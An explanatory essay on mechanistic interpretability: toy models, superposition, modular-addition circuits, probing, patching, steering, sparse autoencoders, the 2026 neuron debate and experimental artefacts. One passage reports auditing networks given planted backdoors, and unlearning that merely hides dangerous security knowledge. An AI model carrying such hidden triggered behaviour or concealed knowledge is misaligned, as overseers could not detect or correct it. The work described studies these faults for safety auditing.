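Liu and his colleagues examined four families of openly available language networks. They found strong superposition in all of them, and the loss fell roughly as 1/m. Some overlap is unavoidable if these networks represent all of their more than 50,000 tokens, because they have at most a few thousand dimensions, so finding it is weak evidence. The match with 1/m is better evidence, because the toy model's prediction could have been wrong. But the toy model has none of the layers between input and output, and other theories also predict power laws. The study supports a claim about how large language networks actually represent tokens, while for more abstract features in the middle layers, the toy model mainly shows how they could be stored.

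Other researchers have since used similar toy models to decide what to look for. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) uses one to study how overlap changes the course of training. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied weights that seem to connect unrelated features only because those features overlap. They consider such weights a central problem in moving from explaining one answer to describing a network's circuits in general.

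### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock face, where 10 + 5 = 3, but the clock can have any number of hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do it with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 = 37. They trained the main network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing.

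The network showed the delayed generalisation called grokking. It soon got every training sum right but still did badly on sums it had not been trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it rather suddenly got nearly all of the other sums right.

Nanda worked out what the trained network was doing. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the positions of a and b using the identities

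cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

and gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

The right answer scores 1, the highest possible. A full turn does not change a cosine, so the network does not need a separate step to subtract 113.

One circle is not enough. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, just short of a full turn. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, an answer wrong by 8 scores about 1.4, and an answer wrong by 1 scores about −2.

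The evidence for this account is unusually good:

- The activations throughout the network rise and fall regularly as the inputs increase, at a handful of frequencies.
- Combinations of the five cosines account for 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores.
- Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing their activations with the formula raised the loss by only 3 per cent and caused no extra mistakes.
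- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output did serious damage, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

The last result is hard to explain if the circles are only a convenient description that the researchers imposed.

Knowing the algorithm also let them see what happened before the sudden improvement. At intervals during training, they measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, and how well without them. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised the training sums and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400 it gradually built the circuit, although its results on new sums barely changed. Its answers to new sums improved only when it then shed what it had memorised. Weight decay seems to drive the change, because the circuit works with smaller weights than memorising does. The networks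 did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty, and with enough training sums there was no delay. Nanda and colleagues could not predict in advance when the improvement would come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since given a theory, for two-layer networks, of how such frequencies emerge from random starting weights.

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found small networks that solve the same problem by a different method, which they called "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock" method that Nanda had found. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that the architecture and training settings affect which circuit a network learns and how many frequencies it uses. If two small networks can solve such a simple task differently, a large network might work differently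 from both.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, therefore looked for the Clock in three language networks with 6 to 8 billion weights, which had learned to add from ordinary text. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the best of the three, Llama3.1-8B, got 98 per cent right. The activations for the numbers lay close to a kind of helix, made up of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a straight line that tracks the number's size. Position on the circle of period 10, for example, gives the last digit.

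To test whether the networks use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J, one of the three, a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with the helix values for the right one. They measured how far this raised the score of the right answer. The table shows the largest effect for two tasks:

| What replaced the activations | Addition | Multiplying by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
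| The actual activations for the right number | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| The fitted helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| A general statistical summary of the same size | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| A polynomial | 3.09 | 4.84 |

The helix did nearly as well as the real activations for addition, but the general summary did better than the helix for multiplication, so the helix doesn't capture everything the network represents about numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the activations just before the answer fit a helix for a + b, and they traced which layers build this helix and which use it to produce the answer.

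Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that a toy network can show how large networks actually work. Without the small network, few people would have thought to look for circles. But the evidence for the helix is stronger than the evidence for the Clock. A network could reach the right point on the a + b helix by adding angles, or by using many rules that each cover some of the sums. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that language networks do arithmetic with many such rules of thumb.

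### What a simplified network is a model of

A quite different way to simplify a network is to fit a short list of rules to its decisions. For a large network that a bank uses to decide on loans, one rule might be "refuse if income is below a certain level and the applicant has missed a payment". Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, calls this a *toy surrogate model*. Its purpose is to give non-experts a rough overall grasp of how the network decides.

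Páez compares such surrogates with toy models in science, such as Schelling's chequerboard. Both are extremely simple, and people use both to draw conclusions about something else. But a toy model usually has the same target as a more detailed model, something in the world, whereas a surrogate's target is another model. The surrogate summarises the correlations that the bank's network relies on, whether or not they reflect the real causes of unpaid loans. Surrogates also work only with inputs that mean something to the people using them, such as income but not single pixels.

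A surrogate has a definite target, so anyone can check it by giving it and the network the same applications and counting the disagreements. Solvable networks can't be checked this way. Deep linear networks and clock-face networks are trained separately, not fitted to a large network's outputs, so there are no outputs to compare, and their link to large networks has to be established by other means.

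Even if the rules gave the same output as the bank's network for every input, the network might still reach its decisions by different steps. Surrogates are therefore better suited to studying which inputs matter, while solvable networks are better suited to studying how a network learns or computes.

One way to justify applying findings from small networks to large ones would be a minimal-model argument, which proves that the omitted details make no difference. The overlap calculation by Liu and colleagues comes closest, because 1/m follows from the geometry of directions whatever the features are. Another way is to test the toy model's prediction in the large network, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did. A more ambitious idea is that networks in general tend to learn the same things, in which case findings about one would apply to others without a new investigation each time.

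### Whether networks learn the same representations

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis* because they thought networks were converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

One measure uses pictures with captions. A researcher gives the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language network, then lists, for each network, the ten items whose activations are closest to those for a given item. If four of the ten are the same in both networks, the overlap for that item is 0.4. With 1,024 captioned pictures, chance would give about 0.01. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items. By both measures, more capable language networks were more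 like vision networks.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this trend comes from the size of the networks. CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated activations, and the score grows as the number of dimensions rises relative to the number of items. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. This means 144 comparisons for two 12-layer networks and 1,600 for two 40-layer networks, so deeper networks have more chances of a good match. Physicists had to allow for the same effect when they searched many masses for an excess of photon pairs.

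To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They took a score that shuffled data rarely exceed as the new zero:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

For example, a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and any score below the threshold becomes 0. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between CKA scores and the language network's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks become more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between those items.

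*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) gives further evidence that the agreement between networks is loose. Its measure counted shared neighbours in full only if the two networks assigned them nearly the same similarity. When the similarities had to agree to within about 0.01, only about 5 per cent of the measured agreement remained.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the negative result about CKA. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, they argue that the correction itself can remove a trend. The threshold depends on how many dimensions a network's activations effectively use, so the correction lowers the scores of some networks more than others. In one family of language networks, it changed the score's correlation with network size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi's group could predict the drop from properties of single networks. When they compared networks at a fixed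 layer instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its direction after the correction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

They also defend the overlap measure against a study that found the overlap collapsed on larger collections of pictures. The ten nearest of 1,000 items are the nearest 1 per cent, but the ten nearest of 100,000 are the nearest 0.01 per cent, a much finer test. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable in some comparisons.

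Even if the original hypothesis is right, it offers little support for reasoning from small networks to large ones. It holds that agreement increases with ability, so the smallest networks should be the worst guide. The exclusive-or networks show how much two small networks can differ. One has identical hidden activations for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the other has identical activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The two give the same answers, yet no input has the same nearest neighbour in both. Convergence would better justify applying a finding from one large network to another. It still would not establish how the networks compute, because the Clock and a set of rules of thumb could both use numbers arranged in the same way.

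Shi and colleagues also tested directly whether findings about solvable networks hold for other networks. They proved two theorems about when separately trained networks will agree, one for a linear network and one for a simplified model of learning by comparison. Experiments on the solvable models confirmed the main predictions, which the researchers had registered beforehand. Several of these predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

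## What do interventions inside a network show?

Kantamneni and Tegmark already knew that GPT-J's activations fit a helix. They replaced the activations with helix values to test whether the network used the helix. Researchers have several methods for reading and altering the inside of a network, and each method supports a different claim. The first exclusive-or network is useful for trying these methods because it is small enough to check by hand. Its unit h1 counts the inputs that are on, h2 is 1 only when both are on, and the output is h1 − 2 × h2.

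### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a network's activations. For example, a probe that answers yes when h1 is above 1.5 correctly identifies whether both inputs are on in all four cases. But the network uses h2, not h1, to correct its count when both inputs are on. A successful probe shows that this kind of classifier can read the information from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

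A probe can fail because the information is missing. No probe could determine from h1 and h2 whether x1 is on, because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) give identical activations. A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong property. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it a board. Simple probes often failed to distinguish squares holding black pieces from squares holding white ones, although more complicated probes nearly always succeeded. The next year Neel Nanda and others tried a description of the board that nobody had thought of, and found that simple probes work very well at detecting whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. This description is natural because the network plays both sides in turn.

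### Removing a part

Ablation means removing a part, usually by fixing its activation at 0 or at its average value. With h2 fixed at 0, the exclusive-or network gives 0, 1, 1 and 2, so h2 matters only when both inputs are on. With h2 fixed at 0.25, its average over the four inputs, the outputs are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and every answer is wrong. An ablation compares the network with one altered version of it, and a different replacement value can give a different result.

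Ablation can also miss a part that contributes a lot to the network's output. Most large language networks are *transformers*. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. *Attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while hidden units process each token separately.

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early transformer, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found a few attention heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When they ablated (removed) those heads, the network's preference for Mary over John fell by only about 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed little began copying the name instead. Ablation alone would have suggested that the main heads hardly mattered.

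### Moving an activation from one run to another

Activation patching tests whether a part carries the difference between two inputs. Suppose someone gives a network the words "The capital of France is" and measures its score for "Paris" minus its score for "Warsaw". The result is 4. With "Poland" in place of "France" it is −1. The researcher then runs the Poland sentence again, but this time gives one part the activation it had for France, and the result is 2.5. The share of the difference that this restores is

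(2.5 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 3.5 / 5 = 70%

It is tempting to say that the part does 70 per cent of the work, but that does not follow. The patched part might have added 5 to the score by itself, which would have restored all of it, while some later part reacted to the change by taking away 1.5. The shares for different parts do not have to add up to 100 per cent either. Suppose that two parts carry the name of the country, and that the network needs either one of them or both:

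| | One part has France's activation, the rest Poland's | One part has Poland's activation, the rest France's |
|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 100% restored | Nothing lost |
| Both parts are needed | Nothing restored | 100% lost |

In one of these cases, someone who patched in only one direction would conclude that neither part matters. Patching in both directions distinguishes the two cases.

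Patching also finds only what differs between the two inputs. Both sentences are about a capital, so a part that registers this has the same activation in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. To find it, the researcher would need another pair, such as "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is".

### Steering

In steering, a researcher raises or lowers a feature and watches how the network's behaviour changes. In a well-known 2024 demonstration, Anthropic took a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude networks and fixed it at ten times its highest normal value. The network then described itself as the bridge.

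This is good evidence that changing the feature is enough to change the behaviour, but weaker evidence about what the feature normally does, since no ordinary text had pushed it anywhere near that value. The exclusive-or network has the same problem. Setting h2 to −1 when one input is on gives an output of 1 + 2 = 3. No pair of inputs, whole numbers or not, can make this network output more than 1, so the result is little evidence of how it handles any real input. Small changes that keep a feature within its normal range are more informative than large ones.

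### Where the candidates come from

A probe needs a property that somebody has thought of, and steering needs a feature to steer. Sparse autoencoders, the extra networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long list, propose candidates. Training lowers the sum

reconstruction error + λ × total activation of the features

where λ is a number that the researcher chooses. A larger λ means that fewer features are active at once and that the copy is less exact. Nothing in the sum refers to meaning. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, guess what it represents, and then need one of the other methods to test the guess.

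The smallest toy model of superposition stores two features in one activation with opposite signs. An autoencoder could learn to decode a positive activation as the first feature and a negative one as the second, which would nearly always be right if the features rarely occur together. When both are present, though, it would detect only the stronger one and underestimate its strength.

Real autoencoders also lose information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language network's activations at a single layer with an autoencoder's copy usually made its predictions as poor as those of a network trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. He added that the usual way of reporting the damage hides this, because a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Under the 2020 scaling law, with its exponent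 of 0.05 for computation, undoing the first rise would take about 300 times as much computation, and undoing the second about 8 times as much. Autoencoders have improved since, but a circuit traced through an autoencoder's features may still leave out whatever the copy left out.

### Induction heads

*Induction heads* were first noticed by chance and later tested causally. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic were studying transformers with one or two layers of attention heads and no hidden units. In the two-layer networks they noticed heads that continue repeated phrases. If a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace and "Ada" appears again, such a head attends to the token that followed the first "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely.

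The researchers worked out from the weights how this happens:

1. A head in the first layer adds to each token's list of numbers a record of the token before it. The list for "Lovelace" now includes the information that "Ada" came just before.
2. At the second "Ada", a head in the second layer searches the earlier tokens for one with that record.
3. It finds "Lovelace" and copies it into the prediction.

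If this account is right, the heads should work on phrases nobody has ever written, and they did continue repeated strings of random tokens. The mechanism also needs two layers, because the second head searches for what the first one wrote, and the one-layer networks had no induction heads.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads explain why language networks predict the later parts of a text better than the beginning. They measured this improvement as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, and followed 34 transformers through training. In networks with at least two layers, the difference grew sharply during a short period early in training, when the induction heads also formed. One-layer networks showed neither change.

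This was only a correlation, so something else could have caused both changes. The researchers therefore altered the architecture so that every head could directly use information about the previous token, which allows induction heads to form in a single layer. One-layer networks then also improved abruptly, and two-layer networks did so earlier. They also removed attention heads one at a time from small trained networks. Predictions in the later parts of texts worsened most when the removed head was an induction head.

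Changing the architecture is the most convincing of these tests because it alters a condition the mechanism needs, rather than the finished heads. Steinle's explorers do the same when they look for indispensable conditions. Olsson's group did the ablations only in small networks, though, and had only the correlation for their largest, which had 13 billion weights.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

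By 2025 researchers could do causal tests of this kind in a commercial language network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a 30-million-feature relative of the sparse autoencoder. To learn how the network writes rhymes, they gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and its second line ended in "rabbit".

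Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the network had written any of the second. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. The activity alone did not show that the features affected the second line, so the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the end of the first line, and the network wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green", which does not rhyme. They repeated the test on 25 poems, and about 70 per cent of the time the line ended in the word whose feature they had added.

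The experiment is persuasive because the network produced a line that led up to "green". If the feature only made "green" more likely as the next word, it would probably appear early or in an odd place. The result also went against what the researchers expected, so they were not just finding what they had looked for. However, they reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the couplet is one of the successes.

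### Whether a feature that people can steer is real

Hacking believed in electrons because physicists used them to investigate something else. Counting a feature as real just because it can be steered would be a far lower standard. A researcher can push any combination of activations up or down, and most pushes change the output, so a network would have infinitely many real features by this standard. In the exclusive-or network, for example, let q be h1 + h2. Adding 1 to both units raises q by 2 and always lowers the output by 1, but q is neither a count nor a correction, and it does not help anyone understand the network.

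Hacking's own standard would require researchers to use features as tools for learning about something else. Shone and Dunlap (2026) come close to this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, using single hidden units, which most researchers call *neurons*. They worked with openly available language networks and chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. They compared a network's neurons before and after further training that gave it a hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor, which appears only in response to some trigger. The neurons helped an auditor find the behaviour, and the auditor's answer could be checked because somebody had planted the behaviour on purpose.

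They also looked at *unlearning*, further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about computer security. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They used neurons to study unlearning, much as the Stanford physicists used electrons to study the weak force.

Success as a tool is still not quite enough. Shone and Dunlap report that their neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These classifiers are therefore better tools for that job, but they are not part of the network. The tool must work because the description of it is true. The physicists could design their source of electrons only because they were right about spin. Similarly, if researchers use a neuron's supposed meaning to correctly predict the result of a new kind of experiment, they have some reason to believe that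 the neuron has that meaning.

Researchers can print out a neuron's activations, so they know the neuron exists, but they can doubt its content, which Williams and colleagues use to mean the information it carries. With an autoencoder's feature, they can also doubt whether the vehicle, the thing that carries the information, exists. Raising the "rabbit" feature changes many activations at once, and "rabbit" may be only a convenient name for that change, just as a hole in a transistor may be only a convenient name for what the electrons are doing.

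### The neuron dispute of 2026

For several years most researchers thought they had to work with such features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) said that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because so many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. When a rater scored neurons from a small network, the median score was 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has room for.

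Superposition does not follow from the observation that neurons respond to several things. As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, this can also happen because the features do not line up with individual neurons. For example, if one neuron computes x1 + x2 and another computes x1 − x2, each responds to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. Adding the two activations and halving the result recovers x1 exactly.

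In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field, himself included, had misread the evidence. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped collect some of that evidence from the image classifier InceptionV1. The most famous neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape they share.

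Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining the network. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. He kept the size and the training pictures the same but changed the architecture in ways that engineers had since adopted to help deep layers learn, and could then easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If networks combined unrelated things in one neuron because they lacked room, the small versions should instead have had the most jumbled neurons.

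The evidence for language networks is less direct. In many of them, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Cammarata counts the two signs, or *poles*, separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language network, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

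As Cammarata says, these figures depend on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it and on what counts as one job. He thinks most neurons that seem to have several jobs started with one and expanded into related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". That is plausible, but someone who looks hard enough can find a connection between almost any two things. A fairer test would have people judge groups of texts without knowing which groups came from a neuron and which were put together at random.

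Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, rely less on such judgements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has many groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only a few of the groups for each token. Their main results were these:

- For each token they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. The loss rose by 2.9 per cent.
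- AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. From the description alone, another network could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
- They removed a neuron and put in activations predicted from its description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired in this way.
- Texts written to fit a description activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

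The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because random text seldom has anything to do with a given topic such as Colorado. The last two results would be harder to get with a wrong description. A 2.9 per cent rise in loss is small but not negligible, since by the 2020 exponent it would take about 1.8 times as much computation to offset. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, and their claim is mostly about strong activations.

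A reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same budget, a 2.9 per cent rise in loss, to 23 open networks. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest network to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. The other families in which every neuron is available for every token showed smaller rises:

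| Family | Number of weights, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

So the share falls, but explaining a single token takes more work. Even if every neuron had one clear function, nobody could hold 286,000 of them in mind. This counts against the hope that clear neurons make a network easy to understand, though it does not refute Cammarata's claim about individual neurons.

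### From what activates a neuron to what it adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. They did this because a neuron adds its activation times one fixed list of numbers, so it can push only in one direction or the exact opposite, whatever activates it.

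They read these contributions with the *Jacobian lens*, a method for finding the concepts that a network is ready to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had introduced it that summer in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that show how much each output changes for a small change in each activation. The lens averages these tables over many positions in texts, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates*. They also warn that some positions give very noisy slopes that spoil the average, and offer a corrected version.

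One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". By the old test, the neuron is clearly polysemantic. An automated description of what activates it does not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure measures something different from Cammarata's 90 per cent. A neuron that added one concept in recipes and an unrelated one in legal texts would pass Shone and Dunlap's test, because it never adds both at once, but would fail Cammarata's, because it has two functions. The studies support the same general conclusion, but neither confirms the other's figure.

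Neurons do respond to texts that seem to have nothing in common, as earlier work observed. The new work casts doubt on the inference that neurons are therefore tangled and that researchers have to untangle them before they can study anything. Sparse autoencoders became popular in large part because researchers accepted that conclusion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) had already undermined it by finding that neurons describe a language network as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and by using neurons to trace circuits.

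Experiments with autoencoder features do not all depend equally on the assumption that the features are basic parts of the network. The feature for "green" changed how the couplet ended, whether it is a basic part or a summary of many neurons. A claim that a network has a certain number of features, or that its autoencoder has found its true parts, is much harder to defend.

Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where there is much more need to save space, but not in the neurons, because overlap in both places would cause too much interference. If this is right, the toy model was a reasonable model of one part of a transformer, and researchers applied it to another. This would not affect the match that Liu and colleagues found between overlap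 and loss, because it concerned how networks represent tokens in the residual stream.

Other researchers doubt that much has changed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best networks. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

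Combinations of neurons clearly do matter for facts. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a network get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally relate to that fact. A researcher who removed them one at a time would see almost no effect, as Wang's group did with the heads that copy "Mary".

Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into components, but now gives more attention to safety work with nearer-term results and to describing networks at several levels of abstraction. For someone who wants to know why a network took a forbidden action, a description of what it was about to put into words may be more useful than a description of 286,000 neurons, even if each neuron is clear.

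## How can a real effect be told from an artefact of the method?

A sparse autoencoder returns a list of features for any network, and a probe always returns a score. Researchers therefore need to know whether such results reflect the network or are artefacts, meaning that the instrument or the analysis produced them. Scientists and philosophers were arguing about how to recognise artefacts long before anyone trained a neural network.

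### The experimenters' regress

In 1985 the sociologist Harry Collins argued that people who look for a new effect face a circular problem. A correct result is one that a good instrument gives, but they can tell whether the instrument is good only by checking whether it gives correct results. A thermometer can be tested against the known boiling point of water, but there is no known result to test against when nobody knows whether the effect exists. Collins called this problem the *experimenters' regress*. He thought that scientists escape it by negotiating, and that their careers and plans for later work influence the outcome.

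Collins's main example was Joseph Weber, an American physicist who reported around 1970 that he had detected gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. Six other experiments found none. Either Weber was wrong or the other detectors were worse than his. In Collins's view, physicists could not settle this from the evidence alone, because to judge the detectors they already had to know whether there were waves to detect.

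The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a different account, in an entry that Collins's main opponent, the physicist and historian Allan Franklin, helped to write. Weber's critics exchanged data and programs to check each other's results. They sent sound pulses of known strength into their detectors and detected them, but Weber could not detect such pulses with his own equipment and method of analysis. The critics also applied his method to their own data, in case their method was missing real waves, and still found nothing. Weber admitted a programming error that had produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had also reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart.

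Collins could reply that a pulse of sound is not a gravitational wave. Boyd (2021), in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, quotes Collins's comparison with a voltmeter. Checking a voltmeter against a known voltage assumes that an unknown voltage will affect it in the same way, which is hardly an assumption at all, since "a voltage is a voltage is a voltage". Assuming the same of sound pulses and gravitational waves is a much larger assumption. The point is fair but does little to help Weber, because a detector that cannot find a pulse of known strength gives people little reason to believe its other results, even though one that finds the pulses might still miss the waves.

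The two sides later moved closer together. Collins has denied that he ever called Weber's critics irrational. In a 2016 publication with Franklin, he accepted that arguments about evidence are necessary to establish a new phenomenon, and said only that they are not sufficient when a dispute is deep.

In an older dispute that Boyd describes, both sides were partly right. In the 1660s Robert Boyle and Christiaan Huygens each had a pump that could remove air from a glass vessel. If a tube of water, closed at the top, stands in the vessel, the water should drop as the pump removes the air holding it up. Huygens found that the water stayed up if he had first removed the air dissolved in it. He took this as a sign of a good pump, while Boyle suspected that Huygens's pump leaked. In 1663 Huygens visited London, and Robert Hooke got the same result with an English pump. Boyle still thought that some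 air might have remained in the vessel.

Modern experiments by Michael Nauenberg, published in 2015, suggest that Boyle was right about the air. Nauenberg estimates that pumps of that period left more than 15% of normal air pressure in the vessel. Normal pressure can hold up about 10.3 metres of water, so 15% can hold up about 1.5 metres, which is more than the 3 or 4 feet (about 1 metre) Boyle was discussing. Ordinary water dropped sooner because gas bubbled out of it and pushed down from the top of the tube. Huygens's effect was real in the sense that others could reproduce it. But the agreement between the Dutch and English pumps did not show that water stays up in a vacuum, because both pumps left air in the vessel.

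### Seeing through different microscopes

Hacking gives one of the best-known replies to worries about artefacts in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book. He points out that biologists also interfere with the specimens they look at. They inject fluid into one part of a cell and watch the needle break through the cell wall, which makes them more confident that the part is where it appears to be. With practice they learn to distinguish real structures from artefacts of the lens or of the way they prepared the specimen. Hacking thought people need theory to build a microscope but not to use one.

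Practice with one kind of instrument is not always enough to tell a real effect from an artefact. Hacking reports that as late as the 1860s scientists seriously debated whether the globules they saw in living material were real. The globules turned out to be artefacts, and more observers with similar lenses would have seen them too.

Hacking's main argument therefore relies on instruments that work in different ways. Blood platelets contain small dark spots called dense bodies, which appear in the same pattern under an electron microscope and under a fluorescence microscope, which collects light that the specimen gives off. Two such different processes would be very unlikely to produce the same false pattern. Hacking also mentioned the tiny metal grids, with a letter in each square, that biologists use to find their place on a specimen. Manufacturers draw the grid large and then shrink it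 photographically. People who view it through a microscope see the letters in the right squares, and they know the image is correct because the manufacturer put the letters there.

One objection is that nobody could tell that two microscopes work differently without a theory of light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this objection but says the argument survives it. That seems right, because the theory is about the instruments and not the dense bodies, so the argument is not circular. But as Deborah Mayo notes in *Philosophy of Scientific Experiment*, ruling out coincidence may show that an effect is real, but it does not necessarily show what kind of thing causes it.

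### Franklin's strategies and Mayo's demand

Scientists often have only one kind of instrument, and astronomers can seldom intervene in what they observe. Franklin therefore collected other strategies that scientists use to defend their results. The most recent version that Boyd discusses has ten. Several of them are easiest to follow from examples:

- **Calibration.** A new spectrometer should show the well-known lines of hydrogen before anyone trusts it with an unknown substance.
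- **Reproducing a known artefact.** A chemist who has to mix a substance with oil should see the spectrum of the oil as well.
- **Excluding alternatives.** Scientists who reported electrical discharges in Saturn's rings argued that faults in transmission, lightning and dust could not explain the signals.
- **Using the result itself.** Galileo's primitive telescope might have produced false spots of light near Jupiter, but hardly spots that moved like a small planetary system.

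Franklin does not think any fixed combination of these strategies guarantees a correct result. Boyd sorts them by importance. She considers it necessary to use calibrated, well-understood instruments, to rule out plausible errors, and to use statistics where relevant. She considers independent confirmation desirable, along with *blind analysis*, in which researchers decide which data to keep without knowing how the decision will affect the result. She treats intervening and reproducing known artefacts as optional.

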